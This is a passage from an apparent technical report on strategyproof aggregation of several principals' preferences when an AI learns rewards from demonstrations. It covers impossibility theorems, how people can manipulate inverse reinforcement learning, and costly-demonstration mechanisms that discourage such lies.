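People may well prefer one day at the beach and one in the mountains to two days in either place. A reward function can express this only if the state includes the history, so that a beach day after a mountain day is a different state from a second beach day. If states record everything that has happened, every trajectory ends in a different state, and any ranking of trajectories is possible again. Whether the theorem applies can therefore depend on how the designer defines the states.

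The restriction extends well beyond the two-state world. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through rewards that depend on the present step and not on the history. They proved that in some environments, no such reward function can reproduce certain orderings of trajectories or policies. For example, if an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do, no such reward function makes the four policies that do so better than all the others. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, reward functions could express only some of the sets. These limits on what a designer can ask for also apply to what a principal can want in the 2020 model.

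### Three routes that do not mix

The impossibility argument can be repaired for worlds in which some choices exclude each other. Suppose the AI must commit at the start to one of three routes, each passing through states that the others don't. A principal can value those states in any way, so all six rankings of the routes are possible. If the AI can do nothing else, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies directly. Under the earlier rule that gave each principal one step, the first step now determines the route, so principal 1 becomes a dictator.

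The AI can usually follow trajectories other than these three routes, but the argument still works if each of the others passes through at least one state that none of the three routes visits. A principal may dislike those states enough to rank the three routes, a, b and c, above every other trajectory, in any order. We now consider only situations in which every principal has such preferences, and a strategyproof mechanism that can produce each of the three routes.

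First, a shared favourite wins. Step 1 of the two-person proof showed this without using any unusual rankings, so it holds here too.

Second, the outcome must be a, b or c. Suppose it were another route. Let the principals switch, one at a time, to a report that puts a first and b and c next. After the last switch everyone ranks a first, so a wins. So one principal's switch must have moved the outcome from another route to a, b or c. But that principal truly prefers all three to everything else, so they would have gained by lying.

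The mechanism therefore chooses among three outcomes that people may rank in any order, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it has a dictator. This conclusion is narrower than Theorem 2 because it covers only situations in which everyone ranks these three routes above all other trajectories. The mechanism might have no dictator when someone prefers another trajectory. Still, a designer who wants to serve several people is unlikely to accept a dictator in the situations it does cover. The result also extends from reports to demonstrations. When α is zero, this follows from the argument about an imagined intermediary who performs the matching actions, and when α is small, it follows from comparing δ and D.

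Economists have studied how many rankings can be removed from a domain before the theorem fails. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen proved one of the main results in 2003, which *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) states precisely. Two outcomes are connected if some permitted ranking puts one first and the other second, and another permitted ranking does the reverse. A domain is linked if the outcomes can be listed so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it. If there are at least three outcomes and the domain is linked, every strategyproof mechanism that chooses an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first is dictatorial.

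The three routes form a linked domain when they are the only outcomes. But in the two-state world, no two outcomes are connected, because the mixed trajectory never comes first and the other two never take the top two places.

A linked domain can be a small fraction of all possible rankings. With m outcomes, it needs 2m − 3 connected pairs, and each pair needs two rankings, so 4m − 6 well-chosen rankings are enough. That is all six possible rankings when there are three outcomes, but only 34 of 3,628,800 when there are ten.

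Small changes to the permitted preferences can also change the result. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* considers groups that divide a budget among projects in whole units, where everyone prefers allocations closer to their own ideal. If the ideals must also be in whole units, some strategyproof mechanisms have no dictator. If the ideals may be fractional but the outcome must still be in whole units, every strategyproof mechanism that can produce every allocation is dictatorial, except when there are only two projects and one unit to spend. The fractional ideals add enough rankings to create a linked domain.

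Linked domains are one family of this kind, and *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (2022) lists several others. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena proved in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (2025) that a further condition on the permitted rankings also forces dictatorship. So the 2020 argument may still hold even though rewards rule out most rankings. That depends on which rankings are left, which in turn depends on whether the AI can mix the things people want.

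### What counts as the outcome

The December paper treats the outcome as one trajectory. This works well if the results of the AI's actions are deterministic. But if they depend partly on chance, the AI can only choose a policy, which makes some trajectories more likely than others.

The July mechanism outputs a policy, but Theorems 2 and 3 are stated in terms of possible trajectories. The difference affects what counts as a duple. Suppose the AI takes a majority vote between two policies in a world full of chance events. Hundreds of trajectories may be possible, but nobody has a reason to lie, because there are only two policies to choose from. So the theorem makes sense here only if its outcomes are policies, not trajectories.

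Principals then compare policies by their expected total rewards, which again restricts the rankings. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. Someone might want the AI to use a different action in each state, without caring which action it uses in which state. Two policies do this, but any reward function that makes both of them optimal also makes the two policies that repeat the same action optimal. No principal in the model can therefore have only the first two as joint favourites. The repair still works for policies, as long as three of them lead through separate states and every other policy has some chance of entering a state that those three avoid.

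An AI system that serves many people usually makes many separate decisions, and people may care about their combined effect. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat this combined effect as the outcome. They describe each possible answer to a query by a list of numerical features. For each query, they subtract one half from the model's probability of giving the first of two possible answers, then multiply the result by the difference between the two answers' features. The model's impact is the average of these products over all queries. Each principal has a weight for every feature, and their welfare is the weighted sum of the impact's components.

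Welfare then adds up over queries, much as rewards add up over the steps of a trajectory, with similar consequences. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that earlier theorems leave random dictatorship as the only acceptable strategyproof mechanism when preferences are less restricted. When preferences are weighted sums, there are other such mechanisms, including ones that settle each query by a separate vote. This assumes that how much someone values one answer doesn't depend on how the AI answers the other queries, which may be reasonable for unrelated questions from different users, but less so for the steps of a single plan.

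The outcome could also be the AI's objective. Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function, and RLHF produces a reward model. Either one ranks every possible behaviour, including those the AI would choose only if better ones were unavailable. A principal who expects the AI to face new situations might care about the whole ranking. The mechanism then takes rankings and returns a ranking, as in Arrow's theorem, and we need to know which of two rankings a principal would prefer as the result.

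Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that people prefer the result that disagrees with their own ranking on fewer pairs of options, a number called the Kemeny distance. The Kemeny rule, the best-known way to combine rankings, picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. In one example, five people submit the rankings abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny rule returns dabc, with a total distance of 13. The fourth person disagrees with this result on four of the six pairs. By reporting cbda instead of bcda, they change the result to cdab, which disagrees with their true ranking on only three.

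Lederer's main theorem extends this beyond the Kemeny rule to any mechanism that treats everyone equally and places one option above another whenever everybody does. No such mechanism is strategyproof if there are at least five options and an even number of people, or four options and a number of people divisible by four. A computer program proved the two base cases, five options with two people and four options with four people, by showing that a logical formula for each has no solution. The formula for the first had over 59 million clauses. Short arguments by hand extend the result to larger numbers, and the proof assistant Isabelle has verified the whole theorem.

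The theorem depends on its conditions on the numbers of options and people. With four options and three or five people, some mechanisms meet all the requirements, and with three options, the Kemeny rule itself is strategyproof. The theorem also depends on the requirement of equal treatment, since other researchers have constructed strategyproof mechanisms that follow unanimous preferences and have no dictator, but treat people unequally. It therefore rules out less than the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which excludes every mechanism without a dictator, not just those that treat people equally.

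The argument also assumes that people may submit any ranking, so applying it to an AI that learns rewards requires the same check as before. It applies directly if the AI's options are four or more routes that don't mix.

The Kemeny distance is a debatable measure of what a principal wants from an AI's objective. It gives a disagreement about the two worst behaviours the same weight as one about the two best, even though the AI may never come close to either of the worst. If a principal instead cares only about the behaviour at the top of the ranking, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. Lederer leaves open whether an intermediate weighting that favours higher positions would allow an attractive strategyproof mechanism.

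## How easily a person can find a profitable lie

Because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem describes only the worst case, a mechanism that isn't strategyproof could still work well if profitable lies were rare, hard to compute, or dependent on information that nobody has. But for one common way of learning from demonstrations, a person can construct a profitable lie with a little algebra.

### Steering an AI that learns from demonstrations

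Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as the miles it covers on each type of road and the number of left turns. The reward of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of its feature counts, w·φ(τ), and the AI has to work out the weights w. It assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, so the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward:

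P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose N principals give one demonstration each. The AI pools them and picks the weights that make the whole set most probable. The logarithm of that probability is

w·[φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τₙ)] − N log Z(w), with n = N.

If we raise the weight on one feature slightly, the first term grows in proportion to the feature's total count in the demonstrations. The term we subtract grows in proportion to N times the feature's expected count in a trajectory drawn from P. At the best weights these two effects cancel for every feature, so the expected feature counts under P equal the average counts in the demonstrations.

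In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues show how a principal can exploit this. If principal 1 wants the AI's feature counts to be t, they can set the average equal to t and solve for their own demonstration:

φ(τ₁) = N·t − [φ(τ₂) + … + φ(τₙ)]

A principal's best lie is therefore N times their own target, minus the sum of what everyone else demonstrates. The principal only needs to know that sum, not who demonstrated what.

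For example, suppose two principals want the AI to spend different amounts of time in a certain region. Principal 1 wants 60%, and principal 2 wants 20% and demonstrates 20%. If principal 1 is honest, the average is 40%. The formula gives 2 × 60 − 20 = 100, so principal 1 should spend the whole demonstration in the region, which raises the average to the 60% it wants.

Principal 2 can respond by exaggerating too. By the same formula, their best demonstration would be 2 × 20 − 100 = −80%, which is impossible, so they stay out of the region altogether. The average falls to 50%. Principal 1 would like to go beyond 100% but can't, so they stay at 100%. Any two people whose targets lie on opposite sides of 50% end up with this same average, so the AI learns who wants more time in the region but not how much either of them wants.

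The same thing can happen when a panel of experts averages its members' estimates. A member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can pull the average up by reporting a higher number than they believe (Dietrich and List 2026, *Collective intelligence through aggregation*). Using the median instead would remove this incentive when the panel is estimating a single quantity.

### When the AI maximises what it has learned

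A principal who wants exactly 60% doesn't quite fit the 2020 model. Rewards in that model add up over time, so someone who could choose any share would want all or nothing. Whether such a person gains by lying depends on how the AI uses the weights it has learned.

If the AI picks its trajectory at random with the probabilities P, its expected feature counts are the average of the demonstrations. A principal's expected reward is therefore the average of what all N demonstrations are worth to them. They control only their own demonstration, so their dominant strategy is to be honest and demonstrate what they like best.

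The AI could instead compute the policy that maximises the learned reward. The example of five principals from the previous section shows the difference. Principal 1 values a, b and c at 1, 0.6 and 0. Two of the others demonstrate b, two demonstrate c, and c wins a tie with b. If each option is its own feature, the learned probabilities equal the shares of the demonstrations, so the option with the highest learned reward is the one the AI saw most often. The table shows what the AI's choice is worth to principal 1 on average, excluding any reward from the demonstration itself.

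| Principal 1 demonstrates | AI picks at random with the learned probabilities | AI maximises the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| a (honest) | 0.44 | 0 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.6 |

So the lie helps the person only if the AI maximises the learned reward. The December paper states the matching condition for the policy that is optimal for that reward, but the condition holds for the random policy. For an AI that maximises, the formula for the best lie is only a rule of thumb. Fickinger and colleagues had treated it as one in July, calling the average feature counts an effective proxy for a result that is hard to optimise directly.

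The July paper tested the rule of thumb on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and a horizon of 40 steps. The AI pooled two people's demonstrations, learned a single reward function from them and followed the policy that maximised it. The second person's weights on the three features were 0.9, 1 and 0. A solver looked for this person's most profitable demonstration, taking into account the reward they would collect while demonstrating and how close the average would come to their target.

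The second person did best by being honest when their partner cared only about the first feature, but when the partner cared only about the third, the solver's best reply was a different trajectory from the honest one. This makes sense because the second person also likes the first feature but gets nothing from the third, so only the partner who wants the third pulls the AI towards something worthless to the second person. The experiment is too small to show how often lying helps. But the best demonstration depended on the partner, so this mechanism is not straightforward, as the July paper's Theorem 4 leads us to expect.

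### Why the calculation is quick

Trying every possible demonstration would take far too long. With four possible moves at each of 40 steps, there are 4⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴. The December paper therefore describes a demonstration by its occupancy measure, which gives the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. On the 5 by 6 grid, that takes only 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 numbers.

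These numbers must satisfy linear equations. The probability of being in a square at one step must equal the total probability of moving there from the step before, and the probabilities at the first step must match the starting conditions. The feature counts are weighted sums of the same numbers, so the task is to minimise a squared distance subject to linear constraints. This is a standard type of quadratic program that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Fickinger and colleagues found that solving it on the grid took very little time, and they concluded that computation is no barrier to lying here.

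This argument has a small gap. The solution may be a random mixture of trajectories, but the principal has to give a single one, which may only come close to the target. This is unlikely to protect the mechanism, because a lie that moves the AI most of the way is still worth telling.

### Mechanisms that are hard to exploit

Some other mechanisms are hard to exploit in the worst case. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, were the first to suggest that this difficulty might protect a vote. They began with a simple procedure for a voter who knows everyone else's ranking and wants a certain option to win. The voter ranks that option first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without beating the chosen one. If no remaining option fits, the voter gives up.

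We can try this on Gibbard's example of Borda's points system, where voter 3 wants w to win. The other two voters give w 5 points, x 7, y 5 and z 3. Voter 3 puts w first, which brings it to 9. Second place is worth 3 points, which would take x to 10, so voter 3 puts y there instead. Putting z third and x last leaves x with 8 points. The resulting ballot is w, y, z, x, the same lie that Gibbard used.

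Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the procedure finds a winning ranking whenever one exists, for any system that gives each option a score and never raises that score when a voter moves the option down. The proof covers Borda's system and plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. It also covers Copeland's method, which scores each option by its wins minus its losses in head-to-head majority votes.

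It does not cover a variant of Copeland's method that breaks ties by adding up the scores of the options that each tied option has beaten. Chess federations use rules like this in tournaments. Under this rule, moving an option up in your ranking can help the rivals that beat it, because they get credit for beating a stronger opponent. The winner is easy to work out, but Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful lie is NP-complete, which means that a solution is easy to check but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast in every case.

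This protection requires a long list of options, because three options have only six possible rankings, and anyone can try them all. It is also established only for the hardest cases. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that to prevent lying in practice, a mechanism would have to be hard to exploit in most cases, or at least in the average case.

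### How often a lie pays

Friedgut and colleagues studied how often a random lie helps the person who tells it. Each person's ranking of three options is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely, and then one person swaps theirs for another random ranking. They proved that the probabilities that this swap gets the person an outcome they prefer, added up over all people, come to at least C·ε⁶. C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the mechanism or the number of people, and ε measures how far the mechanism is from being a dictatorship or having only two possible outcomes. Turning it into either would mean changing the outcome for at least a share ε of all combinations of rankings.

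Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more options, but only for mechanisms that treat all the options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. With n people and k options, they showed that the share of combinations in which somebody can gain by lying is at least

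ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶),

where ε is now the distance from the nearest strategyproof mechanism.

With three people and three options, this bound is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible bound and say that theirs is not tight. It serves their purpose because it shrinks only polynomially as n and k grow, so if a mechanism stays a fixed distance from every strategyproof one, its profitable lies can't become exponentially rare.

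The true share can be much higher. Suppose three people choose among a, b and c by plurality voting, and a wins if each option gets one vote. If two or more people have the same favourite, that option wins and nobody can gain by lying. If all three favourites differ, a wins, and anyone who ranks a last can do better by voting for their second choice. Somebody can gain by lying in 36 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in six.

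Under plurality voting, a person is less likely to gain by lying in a larger group, because a single vote matters only when the leading options are tied or nearly tied. Friedgut and colleagues note that with random rankings, the share of combinations in which a given person can gain by lying falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of people. This means the chance roughly halves each time the group becomes four times as large.

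All of these results assume that every ranking is equally likely, which is rarely true of real groups. People who mostly agree have little to gain by lying, while a group split into a few camps of similar size may offer more opportunities for profitable lies than a random one. Friedgut and colleagues add that even if random lies succeed fairly often overall, only a few people might have those opportunities. So the difficulty of finding a profitable lie could still protect a mechanism in some settings, but nobody can rely on it without knowing something about the people who will use the mechanism.

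### Lying without knowing what others will report

So far, the liar has known what everyone else would report. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied what happens when the liar knows less in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting methods, with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and partial information, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first or who would win if everyone voted honestly, and then chose a ranking to submit.

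The networks learned to exploit Borda's system very effectively. They did poorly against instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Yet a voter with full information can often gain by lying under instant runoff. Voters' ignorance can therefore protect against manipulation, but how much depends on the mechanism.

Computational hardness was a poor guide to how well a method resisted manipulation. Minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad, was one of the two methods that resisted best overall, yet Bartholdi and colleagues had shown that a voter with full information can exploit it easily. Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, resisted less well, although exploiting it is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem) when the number of candidates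 can grow. Holliday and colleagues also suggest that people might use neural networks to help them vote strategically. It would then matter less whether a person could find a profitable lie unaided.

An AI that matches average feature counts does little to stop a principal from finding a profitable lie. The exact formula requires knowing the total of the other demonstrations, but a rough guess is often enough. A principal who is fairly sure that the others will demonstrate less of a feature than she wants knows to exaggerate upward.

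### Honesty that is best on average

If people don't know what others will report, we can ask for a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty gives each person the best result on average, assuming that the others are honest and that everyone knows how likely each set of preferences is. A lie might still have given someone a better result, but they couldn't have known that in advance.

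The vote among three people satisfies this condition if all rankings are equally likely and independent of each other. Take someone who values b at 1, c at 0.6 and a at 0. Each of the other two people is equally likely to vote for a, b or c. Voting for b gives this person 0.62 on average and voting for c gives 0.44, so they should vote honestly. The same is true for every other ranking, whatever the exact utilities. Yet in one out of six combinations of rankings, somebody could have gained by lying.

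The guarantee can fail if the probabilities change. Suppose b is unpopular, and each of the others votes for b with probability 0.1 and for a and c with probability 0.45 each. An honest vote is now worth 0.31 on average, and a vote for c is worth 0.43. This is the reasoning behind the familiar advice not to waste your vote on a candidate who can't win. An AI's designer who relies on Bayesian incentive compatibility therefore has to know what the principals believe about each other, and those beliefs may be wrong or may change.

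*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) proposed a condition that depends less on beliefs. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if the most anyone can expect to gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This must hold for every probability distribution that gives each possible report some chance of occurring, assuming the others' reports are drawn independently from it. The condition is weaker than requiring the gain to vanish for every possible set of reports, because a large group can still have rare ties that one person could break. But it is stronger than approximate Bayesian incentive compatibility, which only has to hold for the one distribution that everybody believes in.

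Azevedo and Budish argue that this condition predicts where lying causes trouble in practice. For example, when many bidders compete for identical government bonds and winners pay what they bid, even a bidder who can't affect the market price should bid less than the bonds are worth to them. If all winners pay the same market price instead, a small bidder gains almost nothing by bidding low. In every large market where Azevedo and Budish found evidence of harmful misreporting, the mechanism failed the condition. The Wharton business school replaced one of these mechanisms, an auction for places on courses, with one that meets the condition. The new training manual told students not to think strategically, because each was only one of 1,600 and could not influence the prices.

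### Small gains for each person can add up

These examples mostly involve dividing things up, so that each person receives something different. The condition is much easier to meet when an AI acts once on behalf of everybody. Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism that treats everyone alike is strategy-proof in the large if nobody ever prefers what another person receives to what they receive themselves. Nobody can have that preference when everybody gets the same outcome. So, with a finite number of possible reports and outcomes, any mechanism that treats the principals alike and produces one shared outcome is strategy-proof in the large, including Borda's system.

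The guarantee means little in this case, since it holds simply because one report hardly affects the result. Suppose 1,000 people demonstrate how much time an AI should spend in a region, and the AI follows the average. If 400 want 80% and 600 want 30%, the honest average is 50%. One person lying alone can move it by at most 0.03 percentage points in the direction they want. But if everyone exaggerates as much as possible, 400 people demonstrate 100% and 600 demonstrate 0%, and the average falls to 40%. No one can then get a better result for themselves by going back to an honest demonstration.

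Dietrich and List note that whether people would lie for such a small gain depends partly on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. In a large group, even a slight dislike of lying could outweigh the expected gain. Yet many voters in national elections abandon their favourite for a candidate with a better chance, although a single vote almost never decides the result.

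The large-group argument also assumes that people act independently and report once each. The pranksters who trained Tay worked together and reported repeatedly. If 100 of the 600 people who want 30% agree to demonstrate 0% while everyone else stays honest, they lower the average by three percentage points. One person who can submit 100 demonstrations under different names can do the same.

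## Making dishonest demonstrations costly

Someone who submits 100 false demonstrations under different names usually loses nothing by it. Fickinger and colleagues propose getting around the theorem by having the AI learn from work that matters to the people doing it, so anyone who does the work wrongly to mislead the AI suffers the consequences. For example, a taxi driver who takes a bad route to influence a navigation system wastes their own time and fuel, so nobody has to fine them.

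They call this a collegial mechanism. Each principal chooses the demonstration that maximises

β · R(own demonstration) + expected R(the AI's trajectory),

where R is the principal's own reward function and β is the weight they put on the demonstration. Since β = α/(1 − α), a demonstration that matters as much to someone as everything the AI does afterwards has a β of 1, and p demonstrations and k runs of equal weight give β = p/k.

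Economists have studied people who can misreport only at a cost. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) traces this work to a 1989 paper by Lacker and Weinberg. Related research assumes that the system can detect any lie too far from the truth. Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a softer version of this assumption, because a large lie is still possible but costs more than a small one.

### How large the weight has to be

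Proposition 2 of the December paper assumes that every reward is a whole number between 0 and M. If β is greater than M, every mechanism is straightforward.

The proof is short when a demonstration is a single action and the AI also takes a single action. Suppose a principal has one favourite action. Demonstrating any other action gives up a reward of at least 1, which lowers the principal's utility by at least β. This lie can raise the principal's reward from the AI's action by at most M, the difference between the best and worst possible rewards. If β is greater than M, lying therefore lowers the principal's total utility, whatever the other principals do and however the AI uses the demonstrations.

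Proposition 3 does not require whole numbers. It uses γ, the smallest gap between anyone's highest reward and their next highest. Anyone who lies now loses at least βγ, so every mechanism is straightforward if β is greater than M/γ.

In the holiday example, principal 1 values the options at 1, 0.6 and 0, so M is 1, γ is 0.4 and the bound is 2.5. In the earlier example with five principals, principal 1 stopped gaining from the lie once α reached 0.6, which corresponds to a β of only 1.5. The bound is higher because it covers every mechanism, including perverse ones. For example, if the AI picked a when principal 1 demonstrated b, and picked c when principal 1 demonstrated a, principal 1 would gain from the lie at any β below 2.5.

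This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because the principals now care about something besides the AI's behaviour. If we count everyone's demonstrations as part of the outcome, a principal with a large enough β prefers any outcome in which they demonstrate their favourite action to any in which they don't, so the domain is no longer unrestricted. The designer can then use plurality voting, or any other non-dictatorial rule with more than two outcomes, and still get honest demonstrations. The propositions don't imply that the rule is good, since honesty is also the best choice under a rule that always picks the least popular option.

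### Longer demonstrations and tied favourites

The December paper states both bounds for demonstrations of any length, but the proof above works only for a single step. Over T steps, the AI's trajectory can be worth as much as T · M, while a person may still lose no more than β by lying.

For example, let principal 1 value a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0, so that M is 2, and let β be 3. Each of five principals demonstrates ten steps. The AI looks only at the last action in each demonstration and repeats the most common one for ten steps. Two of the other principals end with b, two end with c, and c wins a tie with b. If principal 1 demonstrates a throughout, the AI chooses c ten times, which gives them 0. If principal 1 changes only the last action to b, they lose 3 in the demonstration but gain 10 because the AI chooses b ten times. Principal 1 therefore does better by lying, even though β is greater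 than M.

The same proof does work over T steps if β is greater than T · M (20 in this example), provided that actions have deterministic results. If they don't, a lie might only slightly raise the chance of a worse state, and its expected cost could be a small fraction of β. In Proposition 3, T · M also has to replace M, and γ has to be the gap between a person's best and second-best trajectories.

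The loss from lying also depends on how much of the demonstration has to be false. If the AI counted the most common action in each demonstration instead of the last one, principal 1 would have to choose b in at least five of the ten steps, losing at least 15 to gain 10. A designer can therefore increase this loss without changing β by choosing a rule whose result a few false steps can't change.

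Tied favourites are a problem at every value of β. Suppose a principal likes a and b equally and c less, and the AI uses plurality voting. Demonstrating a and demonstrating b are equally rewarding. This principal should demonstrate a if the other four principals are split evenly between a and c, but b if the other four are split evenly between b and c. No demonstration is best in both situations, so the mechanism isn't straightforward, although both propositions allow for ties like this one.

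The harm is limited because the argument from costs still shows that this principal should never demonstrate c. Everyone demonstrates one of their favourites, and the other principals affect only the choice among equal favourites. The July paper avoids the problem by defining a truthful person as one who always chooses one of their best options.

### How much a small weight helps

The bound M/γ can be very large, because some people barely prefer their favourite to their second choice. If γ can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite β makes everybody honest. So Fickinger and colleagues also asked how much a modest β helps, using plurality voting with three voters, three options and ties broken at random. Each voter's utilities for the three options sum to 1.

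Suppose a voter values their best option at x and their second-best at y. If the other two voters agree, their option wins whatever this voter does. If one of them votes for this voter's favourite, this voter should too. In the remaining case, one of them votes for this voter's second choice and the other for this voter's last choice. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 on average because the utilities add up to 1. A vote for the second choice makes it win, which is worth y.

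If the demonstration also counts, honesty gives βx + 1/3 and lying gives βy + y. When β is 0, lying can be the better choice if y is greater than 1/3. When β is 1, it can be the better choice if 2y is greater than x + 1/3.

The possible sets of utilities form a triangle, the simplex, and each condition holds in part of it. By symmetry, we need to consider only the sixth of the simplex where the first option is best and the third is worst, which is a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The line on which honesty and lying are equally good always passes through (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The share of the smaller triangle's area where lying can be beneficial therefore equals the share of the opposite side's length that the line cuts off.

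On that side the worst option is worth 0, and y runs from 0 to 1/2. When β is 0, lying can help for y between 1/3 and 1/2, which is a third of the side. When β is 1, the two choices are equally good at y = 4/9, so lying can help only between 4/9 and 1/2, which is a ninth of the side. The same calculation for any β gives 1/(3(1 + 2β)) as the fraction of the side where lying can help.

| β | α | Value of y above which lying can pay, if the worst option is worth 0 | Share of the simplex where lying can pay |
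|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.337 | 32.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.492 | 1.6% |

The shares for β = 0 and β = 1 match Proposition 4 of the December paper. The July paper also gives 1/9, but as the share of utilities for which people can gain by lying when they announce their preferences but not when they demonstrate them. That share should be 1/3 − 1/9, or 2/9.

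These figures are also shares of the cases in which lying could help a voter in some situation, so they overstate how often anyone would lie. If the other two voters are equally likely to vote for each option, they split in the way that makes lying useful only two times in nine. The chance that a randomly drawn voter can gain by lying is then about 7% with a β of 0 and 2.5% with a β of 1.

Fickinger and colleagues also returned to their grid, where one person was always honest and the other looked for the demonstration that would benefit them most. They added the demonstration's own reward, multiplied by β, to what their lie-finding algorithm maximises. Once β was above about 100, the second person did best by being honest, and the social welfare of the AI's behaviour rose significantly. This figure is hard to compare with the bounds because the algorithm weighs the demonstration's reward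 against a squared distance between feature counts, not against the reward the person gets from the AI. A β of 100 therefore doesn't mean that the demonstration mattered to them 100 times as much as the AI's behaviour.

### Choosing the same thing many times

Asking people to demonstrate more often is one way to raise β. The July paper studies this for several people who take turns operating a shared system. Each person chooses among the same options T times. The AI sees the choices but not the rewards, and then makes one choice itself.

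Suppose someone chooses a favourite in less than a fraction q of their T turns. Each of their other choices gives them at least γ less than a favourite would, so they lose more than (1 − q)Tγ in total. The AI's single choice can't be worth more than M to them. If T is greater than M/((1 − q)γ), they would have done better to choose a favourite every time.

The AI can then take each person's most frequent choice as their vote and follow the plurality. To cast a false vote, a person has to choose something other than a favourite in at least half of their turns. Setting q to 1/2 shows that nobody gains from a false vote if T > 2M/γ. For principal 1 in the holiday example, 2M/γ is 5, so six turns each would be enough.

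The argument assumes that people don't react to each other's choices. In the July paper, people can see earlier choices, and the system's actions affect everyone, no matter who is operating it. Suppose principal 2 chooses a, principal 1's favourite, in every turn, but switches permanently to c if principal 1 ever chooses a. Principal 1 then does better by always choosing b, because they lose less in their own turns than they gain in principal 2's. The designer could rule out such threats by hiding people's choices from each other until everyone has finished, or by having each person work separately.

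### What people do when signals are free or costly

The theory implies that people should adjust a signal more readily when doing so has no downside for them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested how people adapt to an algorithm by analysing the behaviour of 657 people on a music player built for the study. Clicking "like" doesn't make a session less pleasant, but sitting through a disliked song or cutting short an enjoyable one does. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, some participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The songs were random in every case.

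The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4. Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had been told about listening time seemed to vary it more from song to song, but the evidence was weak. These results fit the idea that costly behaviour is harder to change.

But participants with more at stake did listen differently, even though doing so could make listening less enjoyable. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end of the study, and the other half believed the researchers were studying the public's taste. Those expecting recommendations skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants gave up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more feedback. They were training recommendations for themselves, though, so much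 of the difference may have come from trying to teach the algorithm rather than deceive it.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, analyse a model with the same two parts as the 2020 papers. People first choose what to watch from a varied selection, then the system recommends something based on what they watched. The recommendation has a weight of δ/(1 − δ), where δ measures how much people care about the future. In this report's notation, β is (1 − δ)/δ. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, some people will distort what they watch once δ is high enough.

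In their example, the future matters twice as much as the present, so β is 1/2. A larger and a smaller group each have their own favourite kind of content, and both also enjoy popular content. The system treats watching popular content as a sign that someone belongs to the larger group, unless they also watch the smaller group's content. If people in the smaller group like nearly all popular content and nearly all of their favourite kind, each of them loses about 0.33 at first by skipping popular content, but their chance of getting the right recommendation rises from about 80% to 100%, which is worth about 0.41. People in the larger group have almost no reason to change what they watch. The same β can therefore keep one group honest but not another.

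Haupt and colleagues argue that a system can take explicit feedback, such as likes, more or less at face value, because people don't have to give up anything they enjoy to send it. This seems to contradict the case for collegial mechanisms, but the settings differ. Their system serves each person separately and tries to satisfy that person's preferences, so such feedback is a convenient way to teach it. When one AI makes a single choice for people who disagree, they can just as easily use such feedback to mislead it.

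### What honest demonstrations leave out

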